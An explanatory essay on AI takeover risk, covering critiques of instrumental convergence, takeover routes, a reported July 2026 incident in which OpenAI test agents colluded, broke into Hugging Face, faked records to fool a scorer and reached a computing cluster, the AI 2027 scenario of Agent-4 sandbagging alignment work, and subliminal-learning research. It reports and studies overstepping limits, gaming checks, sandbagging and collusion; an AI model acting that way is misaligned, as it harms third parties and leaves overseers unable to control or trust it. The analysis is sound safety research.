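Instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how an AI system will choose between modest advantages, but it becomes more reliable when the system has a real chance of taking over and gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever the system's goals, it could not do better than being able to bring about any outcome it liked.

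### Thorstad's case against the argument

An agent may find power useful and still not seize it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting takeover must show that a wide range of AI systems would probably pursue some goal so far that humanity would permanently lose power if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

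The common informal argument that misaligned AI would take over has two premises. The first, Misaligned Deployment, is that people will soon build and use a wide range of misaligned systems. The second, Misaligned Disempowerment, is that such systems would probably pursue some aim to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad thinks the two premises need different meanings of "misaligned". Misaligned Deployment is easy to believe if the word covers small faults, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But nobody should expect a system to seize the world over a fault that small, so Misaligned Disempowerment is plausible only if the fault is severe. Thorstad describes two faults that might be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less wrong than it should. In rapid swamping, it may recognise the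 wrong but value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. If "misaligned" means something this serious, people need a much stronger reason to believe that developers will release many misaligned systems.

Researchers have many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goals, but Thorstad doesn't think these examples provide that reason. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys but also learned to seek keys for their own sake, so when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. These systems were very simple, and none of their errors was nearly as severe as the argument requires.

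Modern language models are much better at understanding what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model available. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He also rejects the best-known attempt to prove the point mathematically, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They study systems that collect rewards as they move from state to state. Once people shut a system down, it stays in one state for ever, whereas a system that keeps running can still reach many others. They consider every way of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states, and find that in suitable environments at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. They conjecture that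 the best strategies would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also shows that the result depends on how shutdown is represented. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going to Dreamland. If the theorem predicts behaviour well, developers have an easy fix. If an intelligent system would treat Dreamland as little different from being switched off, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

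The theorem also doesn't account for where a system's values come from. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Many possible rearrangements of his values would make him prefer to rob her, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made those unlikely, so he didn't avoid them by luck. The same may be true of a capable AI system that has had reasonably good training.

### How much of the argument survives

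Thorstad's criticism of the theorem seems right, and part of it also applies to Tarsney's model, which treats every rearrangement of a system's values as equally likely. That would be sensible if we knew nothing about a system's goals, but developers know something about them because they choose the training.

But the argument could succeed with a weaker conclusion. Tarsney suggests that if many goals favour power, developers should not be extremely confident that they have avoided all of them. Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad asks what a wide range of systems would probably do, while Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power on a damaging scale. If one developer in fifty released a system with catastrophic underweighting, Carlsmith's premise could be true even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit were false. The difference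 matters less for his fifth premise, because well-behaved systems could help people stop the dangerous ones.

The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence either way. It suggests that the model can identify what people consider right, but a scheming system could do that too and would have good reason to answer well.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin separately objects that extreme power may be no more useful to a system than a moderate amount, and that seeking it has drawbacks. A specialised method might also work better than a general one. For example, a system with the goal of curing a disease may do best to study the disease rather than seek power.

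The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), reply that this depends on the goal. The goal "have fun tonight" is easy to satisfy, but "maximise pleasure" has no limit in space or time, so more power would nearly always help. They think developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A system could also seek power while using a specialised method. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too.

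Other critics doubt that AI systems will have stable goals. Training might leave a system with competing habits, each triggered by particular situations, much like quick human decisions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system able to do all human intellectual work should be able to plan, and that by planning it would find out how useful power is. Even a system that ran on habits might seek power, since training favours habits that help it reach goals.

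Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also disagree with Thorstad about how much world domination appeals to people. He thinks most normal humans find the prospect unappealing, while they think many would take control of humanity if they could do it securely. Both views are guesses, and it isn't clear that either applies to AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument for takeover is credible given present research, and they say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

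### Bargaining instead of fighting

A system that wants power might do better to negotiate than to attempt a takeover. If the attempt failed, people would probably shut the system down. Even if it succeeded, the fighting might destroy much of what the system hoped to gain. People would have at least as much to lose, so both sides might prefer a deal.

The stronger the system is, the more people would have to give up to make a deal with it. Suppose that if it fights, it has a probability *p* of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing. If it cares only about the share of resources it can expect, it should accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*. At a 30 per cent chance of victory, people could keep the peace by giving up a little over 30 per cent, but at 99 per cent they would have to give up nearly everything. They could offer less if a war would be very destructive or if the system's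 goals needed only limited resources.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI system sufficiently superior to humans could easily disempower them, and would therefore need few resources to do it. Bargaining offers little protection against such a system.

The calculation also depends on somebody being able to guarantee the system's share, and people would need a guarantee that the system will keep its side of the deal. A system that expects to be much stronger next year has a reason to sign an agreement now and break it later, which gives people who foresee this a reason not to sign. Carlsmith imagines humans sharing power with misaligned AI because they can't remove it, or because a fight would be too destructive. He considers that situation already dire and doubts that it would last.

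Bargaining therefore makes open conflict less likely while people and AI systems are roughly equal in power. It offers less reassurance once AI systems are stronger, unless people find a way to hold them to their promises.

### How a takeover could happen

An AI that wants power also needs the ability to get it. Carlsmith points out that a system can outperform any individual expert and still be no match for a large organisation with good technology, including AI systems that work for it. An AI that was brilliant at hacking by today's standards would still have to beat the defences of its own time.

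A misaligned AI might seize power suddenly after a long period of apparent loyalty. It would need long-term aims, the ability to judge when an attempt would succeed, and enough self-control to behave well until then. It would also need extensive access beforehand, perhaps to computing centres, automated factories or weapons, which a handoff could provide. Carlsmith thinks such a system might keep behaving well long after its release, because open defiance wouldn't be worth the risk while people could still correct it. Its incentives might then change for reasons outside its control, for example if other misaligned systems threw society into disorder.

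The physical world is a serious obstacle to this kind of takeover. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Until robots can do the work, a system also needs people to maintain the machines it runs on. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, but each makes discovery more likely.

AI systems could instead gain control slowly, by being useful. Carlsmith compares them to imaginary chimpanzees that are clever enough to design vaccines and help their users win elections, but that would seize power in some circumstances. Even people who knew the danger would be tempted to use the chimpanzees in a pandemic, and politicians who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. AI systems could acquire money, contracts and control of infrastructure in the same way, and they might persuade officials and voters to support them.

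A slow takeover requires less of a lead in ability than a sudden one, but it gives people more opportunities to intervene and depends on them tolerating it or failing to notice. It would get easier as power grids, factories and armed forces became automated, even if the AI systems got no smarter. The result might look like gradual disempowerment, except that the AI systems would be gathering control deliberately.

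Many AI systems could also act together, and none of them would have to be exceptional if they could divide up the work and combine what they learned. They would need a way to communicate, some reason to help one another, and access to different parts of whatever they wanted to control. Carlsmith thinks that copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do, and that systems with quite different aims might also cooperate against humans. But a large group is harder to hide than a single system, and any member could alert people or refuse to take part.

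These routes could overlap. For example, a group of AI systems might gain control of the company that made them and use it to build later systems that share their aims.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

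OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. Some exercises were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some agents stuck on impossible exercises found a way to communicate through shared company software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

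Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

They did so as an organised group. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own results but would give everyone else information.

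The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would help them understand how the scorer worked. One found working login details exposed on the internet, and from 11 July the agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 already established on the message board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answers.

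According to a timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained administrator access to several groups of machines. Most of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI found out only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had used keys the first agents left behind to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

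The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act together on a large scale without permission. The agents involved developed leaders, a division of labour and rules for sharing equipment, although they sometimes quarrelled and got in one another's way. In a passage in the newsletter Import AI (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says they often helped their "peers" even when it did nothing for their own task. This matters because AI systems that pursued only their own tasks would find it harder to cooperate in a takeover.

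The attack also shows instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, and to achieve it they sought information, allies, login details and control over other people's computers.

The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Thorstad's optimism about moral understanding. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in anyway because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help one another. They gave too little weight to another company's security, but that is much less serious than giving too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity.

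The agents were misaligned, but none of this is evidence that they were scheming to gain power for themselves. They sought access to get a better score, and they became less interested in Hugging Face partly because they were finding little there that would help them trick the scorer. The investigators found small fake entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. Whenever they saw agents explain why they wanted to tamper with their records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

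The investigators can't rule out more dangerous motives either. The agreed scope of their investigation left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. As Mother Jones reports in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

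*Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, from TechCentral.ie, quotes OpenAI as calling the incident a "warning shot". Carlsmith used the same term in 2021 for misbehaviour by AI systems still weak enough for people to correct. His examples included breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating rewards. He thought such events could help by prompting companies and governments to act, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. OpenAI has promised to restrict its agents' internet access, isolate them better and monitor their reasoning more closely.

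Carlsmith also gave reasons why warning shots might not be enough. A developer that punishes a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that people won't detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging what they can get away with, so they may misbehave less visibly even if they are no safer. If OpenAI has no further incidents like this one, its changes may have worked, or its agents may have become more careful not to get caught.

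### Expert estimates

In August 2026, Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover in which the systems first gain control of the AI company. Mother Jones also quotes her as saying she is unsure whether people will get another warning before it is too late.

Cotra was judging how far AI systems have come from ordinary cheating towards a takeover. She was not saying that the chance of takeover is more than 50 per cent. The systems may still have the hardest parts ahead, such as gaining physical power and defeating people who are trying to stop them.

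Carlsmith's estimates give only the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. They exclude takeovers that people manage to reverse, and even the later estimate, more than 10 per cent, dates from over four years before the attack on Hugging Face.

Thorstad acknowledges that many AI researchers have expressed sympathy in surveys, including some from 2016 and 2022, for claims that AI poses an existential risk. But existential risk from AI includes much more than takeover, so a researcher could take it seriously and still think a takeover unlikely.

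The July attack gives some support to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, because a leading developer's training had failed to prevent agents from seeking unauthorised access on a large scale. However, the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the agents were undergoing a test at the time. The attack provides less evidence about the fifth premise. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, which suggests that people can still contain systems like these, but OpenAI did not notice what its own agents had been doing until 19 July.

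## Misaligned successor systems

Handing power to an AI system can go wrong even if the system never tries to keep it. Suppose a company lets an AI system design and train its next model. The system makes a full effort to do what the company wants, but the new model turns out to have aims that everyone would reject. The company now depends on a successor it can't trust, and the people who might have noticed the fault no longer do the work. Even if the successor never seizes power, nobody can safely use it to build the model after it.

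An AI could deliberately build a misaligned successor to serve its own aims. It could also build one through negligence, if it means well but lacks the judgement or the time to align a system stronger than itself. Or the successor could inherit an unwanted trait through its training data without any person or AI noticing. These cases need different remedies. Better lie detection might expose deliberate sabotage, but it won't help when an AI sincerely believes it has done a good job. Neither honesty nor good judgement will stop a trait from being passed on if nobody can see it in the data.

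### A successor that serves its maker

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) works through the deliberate case in detail. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up liking success and faster AI progress, and treats everything else as a nuisance, much as a chief executive might treat regulations.

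Agent-4 still does most of what people ask, partly from habit and partly because they would retrain it if it stopped being useful. But it deliberately does poor work on the small fraction of alignment research that might expose its misalignment or solve the problem. It doesn't need to escape from the company's computers, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps looking loyal.

OpenBrain comes close to stopping this. An older system, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately underperforming. Probes, tools for reading a network's internal activity, also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover at odd moments. But the probes give false alarms, the rest of the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two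 months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee overseeing the project votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then has an alignment problem of its own. Like the people who built it, it knows little at first about how an AI's goals work. Its own drives are a jumble, and it has to decide which are its real goals before it can pass them on. Even with 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed, it puts most of these questions off. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever way it wants. When people ask about the research, it gives needlessly confusing explanations, because clear ones might help them align Agent-4.

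Misaligned successors are therefore a risk to a misaligned AI too. If it can't make a smarter system loyal to itself, building one means giving up its own future, much as humanity would be giving up its own. That could lead it to stall, or to sabotage research that would lead to its replacement, as Agent-4 does in the story. It might even have reason to warn people that nobody is ready to build the next system.

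This gives people some protection, but probably not for long. A system that expects people to discover its real aims may have an incentive to build something powerful before they do. The protection also disappears once the system has learned how to make a successor loyal. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe that as a difficult technical problem and assume that Agent-4 can solve it. The knowledge required would be close to what its makers needed to align Agent-4 in the first place.

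Today's AI systems, or at least recent ones, may not yet be capable of deliberate sabotage. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* quoted Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which found that the model probably couldn't carry out significant subtle sabotage without it often becoming obvious. That assessment covers only one model, so Anthropic would have to repeat it for every stronger one. If it relied on AI systems to do so, it would need to know that they weren't covering for one another.

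### A well-meaning AI that does the job badly

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 has already failed to align its successor, Agent-4, before Agent-4 betrays anyone. Agent-3 has learned to be honest about things its trainers can check and to say what people want to hear about everything else, but it isn't plotting against the company, OpenBrain. When asked about the race to build more powerful AI, it gives measured answers that suit OpenBrain's staff.

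OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3 using existing methods, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align its successor. The first step partly succeeds. The check is inconclusive because Agent-3's behaviour is consistent both with having absorbed the company's rules and with biding its time, but OpenBrain goes ahead with the third step anyway.

The many copies of Agent-3 more or less try to align Agent-4. They fail for much the same reasons as the human staff did. They are not good enough at telling success from failure, and the people in charge won't sacrifice enough performance for safety. Agent-3's tests are also shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them as tests and behaves well during them. People can't easily catch these mistakes because they need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one.

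An AI could pass every test of good character and still be bad at judging whether a new kind of mind is safe. One commenter, who broadly agreed with letting AI systems pass safety work on to their successors, compared this to putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. If he wrecked it, nobody would conclude that he had been faking his kindness. He would have lacked a skill that his life as a musician had never tested.

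In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists skills of this sort that AI companies might neglect, such as foreseeing safety problems and doing research in areas where even the basic concepts are confused. Ordinary commercial pressure may help more than expected, because customers also want systems that can handle messy work. Greenblatt thinks this pressure will deal with at least part of some of the hardest difficulties.

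Even an AI with excellent judgement, which knows exactly how to test its successor, might not have time to run the tests because a rival company is about to build something worse. Greenblatt accepts that building a system before anyone is confident in its alignment could sometimes reduce the overall risk, for example if that system could slow the rivals down. If the successor then turns out to be misaligned, "negligent" is too harsh a word for the AI that built it, since taking that risk on everyone's behalf may have been sensible.

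### Traits that pass through training data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

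The student often names the teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists for each experiment and judged each student on 5,000 answers. Before training, one of their Qwen models mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent when its opening instructions gave its name as Qwen, and in up to 97.9 per cent when they gave its name as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

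Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which requires the teacher and student to start with identical weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. Suppose some training then changes the teacher's weights. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, its own weights move in a direction aligned with that change, provided certain conditions hold. The student may therefore pick up traits the teacher gained in training, such as a love of cats, even when the imitation data is about something else entirely.

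If subliminal learning needs a shared starting point, a developer could guard against it by training each successor on data from an unrelated model. Early tests were encouraging. Cloud and colleagues had not found the effect between models with independent starting points, and neither did *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from two families, OLMo and Qwen. After training on data from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, a Qwen student chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent before. Preferences for cats and dogs did not transfer either.

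Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, published in October. They ran thousands of experiments on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. They counted how many students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control did.

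| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
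| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Even the weakest of these effects is unlikely to be due to chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while chance alone would have produced more than 229 only one time in twenty. A shared starting point therefore isn't strictly necessary for transfer, though in Pythia models it still makes a large difference to the typical result. In OLMo models, students that shared the teacher's starting weights but not its training data did no better than students that shared neither. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training so long that the students had got worse at ordinary language.

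The precaution does even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, the student writes some text and the teacher gives a probability for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a liking for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the signal is less hidden here, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear". Transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed the names of animals from a version of this training, and there was almost none from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. The finding matters because developers increasingly train new models this way.

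Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained the whole network. It also faded when the student's opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. The student that had mentioned wolves in half its answers then did so in only 13 to 20 per cent. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training a whole network, though only in a small model. LoRA is therefore not essential, but Nief and colleagues may still be right that the effect is unreliable in the larger chat models they studied.

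Filtering the data is not a dependable defence. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared. Students still picked up 40 to 92 per cent of the teacher's preference in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A filter for suspicious words or patterns would find nothing in such a list.

Questioning a teacher model also doesn't settle how much of a preference it will pass on. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to make some teachers like bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document rather than the end, the teacher liked bears about as much but passed on substantially less of the preference. Some models were also good at transmitting a preference but poor at acquiring one. A developer who tested a model only on copies of itself could therefore miss a risk to the model's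 successors.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined thirty traits and found consistent clusters in which training on one trait affected related ones, although the results for individual traits varied widely.

A liking for bears is harmless, and a desire for power may not pass between models in the same way. Other researchers have begun to study misalignment itself. For now, the experiments give the most reason for concern about successors that start as copies of the system that trains them. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is one of these, since it starts as a copy of Agent-3. Agent-5 has a substantially different design, so it would probably be less likely to pick up a trait by accident.

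### Whether errors shrink or grow

A single bad successor might be repairable, but a long chain of successors is more worrying because each system helps determine what the next one is like. Two examples with invented numbers show what the risk depends on.

Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of going irreparably wrong, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of ten generations goes wrong is

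1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. A risk that seems tolerable once is much less so after ten repetitions. But the assumption of a constant risk does most of the work. If better systems halved the danger each time, so that it went from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and so on, the total would be only about 4 per cent, however many generations followed. If the danger instead rose by a fifth each time, ten generations would bring the total to about 42 per cent.

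Independence is doubtful too. If all ten systems rely on the same flawed test, they may all pass or all fail together.

The other illustration follows the size of an error instead of the chance of a disaster. Let *e*(*t*) be the error in generation *t*, which could mean the share of important, hard-to-check decisions in which the system departs from what people would want. Then let

*e*(*t* + 1) = *r* · *e*(*t*) + *d*

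Here *r* is how much of the old error carries over into the next system, and *d* is the new error that each round of training adds. If *r* is below 1, the older system removes at least some of its own faults before they reach the next one. If *r* is above 1, its faults make it worse at spotting faults in its successor. Starting with an error of 0.10 and adding 0.01 each time gives very different results:

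| Generation | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.209 |
| Long run | Tends to 0.02 | Stays at 0.10 | Keeps growing |

When *r* is below 1, the error tends towards *d*/(1 − *r*). It never reaches zero, because each generation adds new mistakes. The middle column shows that some correction may not reduce the error at all. At *r* = 1.2, the system would be wrong more than half the time by the eighth generation.

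Nobody knows the value of *r* for real AI systems, or whether it is a single number. Subliminal learning is a reason to expect some error to carry over, but the experiments on it don't include an older system trying to find and remove the error.

### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt's basin of good deference is the hope that people can start the chain with systems good enough to keep the error shrinking. It resembles an older idea that a sufficiently corrigible system, meaning one willing enough to let people correct it, would help people make its successors more corrigible still. Greenblatt thinks corrigibility isn't enough, because the systems must also make each generation wiser and more competent than ordinary work on capabilities would.

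The simple equation can't represent the edge of a basin, because with a fixed *r* below 1 the error settles down from any starting point. For the equation to represent Greenblatt's idea, *r* has to depend on how good the system already is. Suppose, again for illustration, that *r* is 0.5 when the error is below 0.20 and 1.2 when it is above. A chain that starts at 0.19 goes to 0.105 and keeps improving. A chain that starts at 0.21 goes to 0.262, then 0.324, and keeps getting worse. People inspecting the two starting systems might see no difference.

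Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to enter. Without a basin, people could still give AI systems other work, but could not leave them to make each new generation trustworthy. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

People don't need to hand over everything at once. If the systems were ready for all the work except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation was good enough. Greenblatt thinks it is harder to build systems that can safely match the best human experts for about a month than to get from there to systems that stay reliable through a decade's worth of work.

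Staying in the basin takes extra effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax. He measures the effort needed to keep the systems trustworthy at a given level of capability as a percentage of the effort needed to reach that level. If the capability work would take two months, a tax of 50 per cent would add one month of safety work at the same level of effort. A tax of 1,000 per cent, the kind of extreme he considers possible, would add twenty months, and a developer with a rival two months behind would not have that much time.

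He has some reasons to think the tax will fall. Safety work may benefit more than capabilities work from additional thinking, which AI systems will make abundant, and less from additional computing power. The systems can also gain time by negotiating with rivals, and make rivals less dangerous by sharing what they learn about safety. However, if nobody can measure trustworthiness well, the systems themselves won't know how large the tax is. They might waste months on problems they had already solved, or stop too early.

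Greenblatt's guess of a better than 90 per cent chance of success assumes a good start, no scheming and a lead of about a month. If the risk were spread evenly over ten generations, a 90 per cent chance of success would require a failure rate of only about 1 per cent in each, half the rate in the first illustration. If the chance of a good start were only 50 per cent, a 90 per cent chance of success afterwards would give 45 per cent overall.

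### Clymer, Yudkowsky and answers that nobody can check

In February 2025, the safety researcher Josh Clymer argued that people should aim to hand alignment research to AI. In his view, human researchers only need to replace themselves safely with AI systems about as good as they are, and those systems can then work out how to align a superintelligence. Like Greenblatt, he expects such systems to be easier to test than superhuman ones and still fast. At ten times human speed, they would do five years of work in six months.

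Clymer asks whether handing the work to AI agents would be safer than keeping people in charge, which is a lower standard than whether it would be safe. Human supervisors make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of alarms. They may also be supervising in name only. If AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, a person who clicks "approve" isn't really checking the work. So Clymer would hand over the work if the agents were as capable as the people they replaced and could be trusted to keep behaving as well as they had in testing.

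To show how trust could extend to stronger systems, Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher for three months. Copies of it build and check a system that can work faithfully for six months, which builds one that can do so for a year, and so on up to decades. No system has to judge a successor very different from itself. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation nudges the ball away from the middle, but it rolls back if the nudges are small and the systems keep correcting them. He admits he doesn't know whether real systems behave like this.

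Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the plan fails at the start. Machine learning lets people train a system to solve a problem if they can check whether it has succeeded. But people can't reliably tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, so if they reward the arguments they like, they will get a system that is good at producing arguments they like.

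His example was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that he believed had been far too relaxed about AI in 2020. He imagined it holding essay contests to find its mistakes, with judges who kept giving the prize to essays that said the danger was even smaller than it thought. He asked how the foundation could use those judgements to train an AI that would tell it the truth. He said his own institute would have the same problem. He wanted one simple principle that avoided this problem, and compared complicated plans without one to designs for perpetual-motion machines whose inventors have lost track of the physics.

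Clymer answered that developers should train AI to imitate how people improve their opinions rather than their current opinions. Developers could check whether a system revises its views in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't secretly misaligned, then after thinking for a long time it should reach roughly the conclusions people would have reached in the same time.

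This answers only part of the objection. People can test a way of reasoning on questions whose answers they will learn later, which they can't do with a verdict on the safety of superintelligence. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a sensible change of mind, and a foundation with complacent judges might pick complacent reasoning. A system could also reason well about questions with clear answers and badly about the ones that matter most.

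Other critics objected to the chain itself. Some work has to happen in order, so ten researchers with three months each can't always do what one researcher does in six. Clymer conceded that his chain was probably a poor way to build such systems and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss. He expected developers to train AI mainly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust it for tasks that are harder to check. The dispute is then about whether good work on checkable tasks carries over to the uncheckable task of making a successor safe. Greenblatt, who favours extensive testing, expects this to be difficult even if the tests are nearly perfect and the AI isn't scheming.

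Clymer's answer also relies on the system not being secretly misaligned. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a successful imitation of him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer said he wouldn't be surprised if that happened by default, and that preventing it was the main job left for people. Critics then asked what a developer should do on catching a system that was plotting. Training it not to show signs of plotting may teach it to hide them. One reply was that the developer should use the detector only for testing, discard a system that is caught, train another by a different method, and test again. That gives each system much less chance to learn how to beat the detector. But if the developer repeats this often enough, it may eventually select a system that passes because its plotting is harder to detect.

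Clymer's second line of defence was to have AI agents watch one another, so that none could misbehave without coordinating with others. He pointed out that Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for nearly a decade after most of the country had come to hate him, partly because his opponents found it hard to act together. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this comparison, since hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were soon working together. Clymer had also warned that AI agents might be so alike that their checks on one another could fail all at once.

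### AI research by AI in 2026

Clymer expected that within a couple of years, AI companies could make a strong case for handing over the work. The evidence from 2026 supports him more on capability than on judgement.

Anthropic has reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out safety research, mitigated ten alignment failures. A well-meaning AI would have to do this kind of work for its successors. But people can only count a failure as mitigated if they have recognised it and can measure whether it has become less serious. Even if the agents compared well with human researchers on such problems, that would be little evidence about problems that nobody has noticed yet, and Yudkowsky's objection is about work that people can't score.

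More open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Testing a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers gave a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and human researchers also produce work that their colleagues reject. Still, the agents could carry out a research project without producing something that experts found convincing, which is the kind of failure to fear on the negligent route to a bad successor. Human experts were available to reject the work in this case, but after full deference other AI systems would make that judgement.

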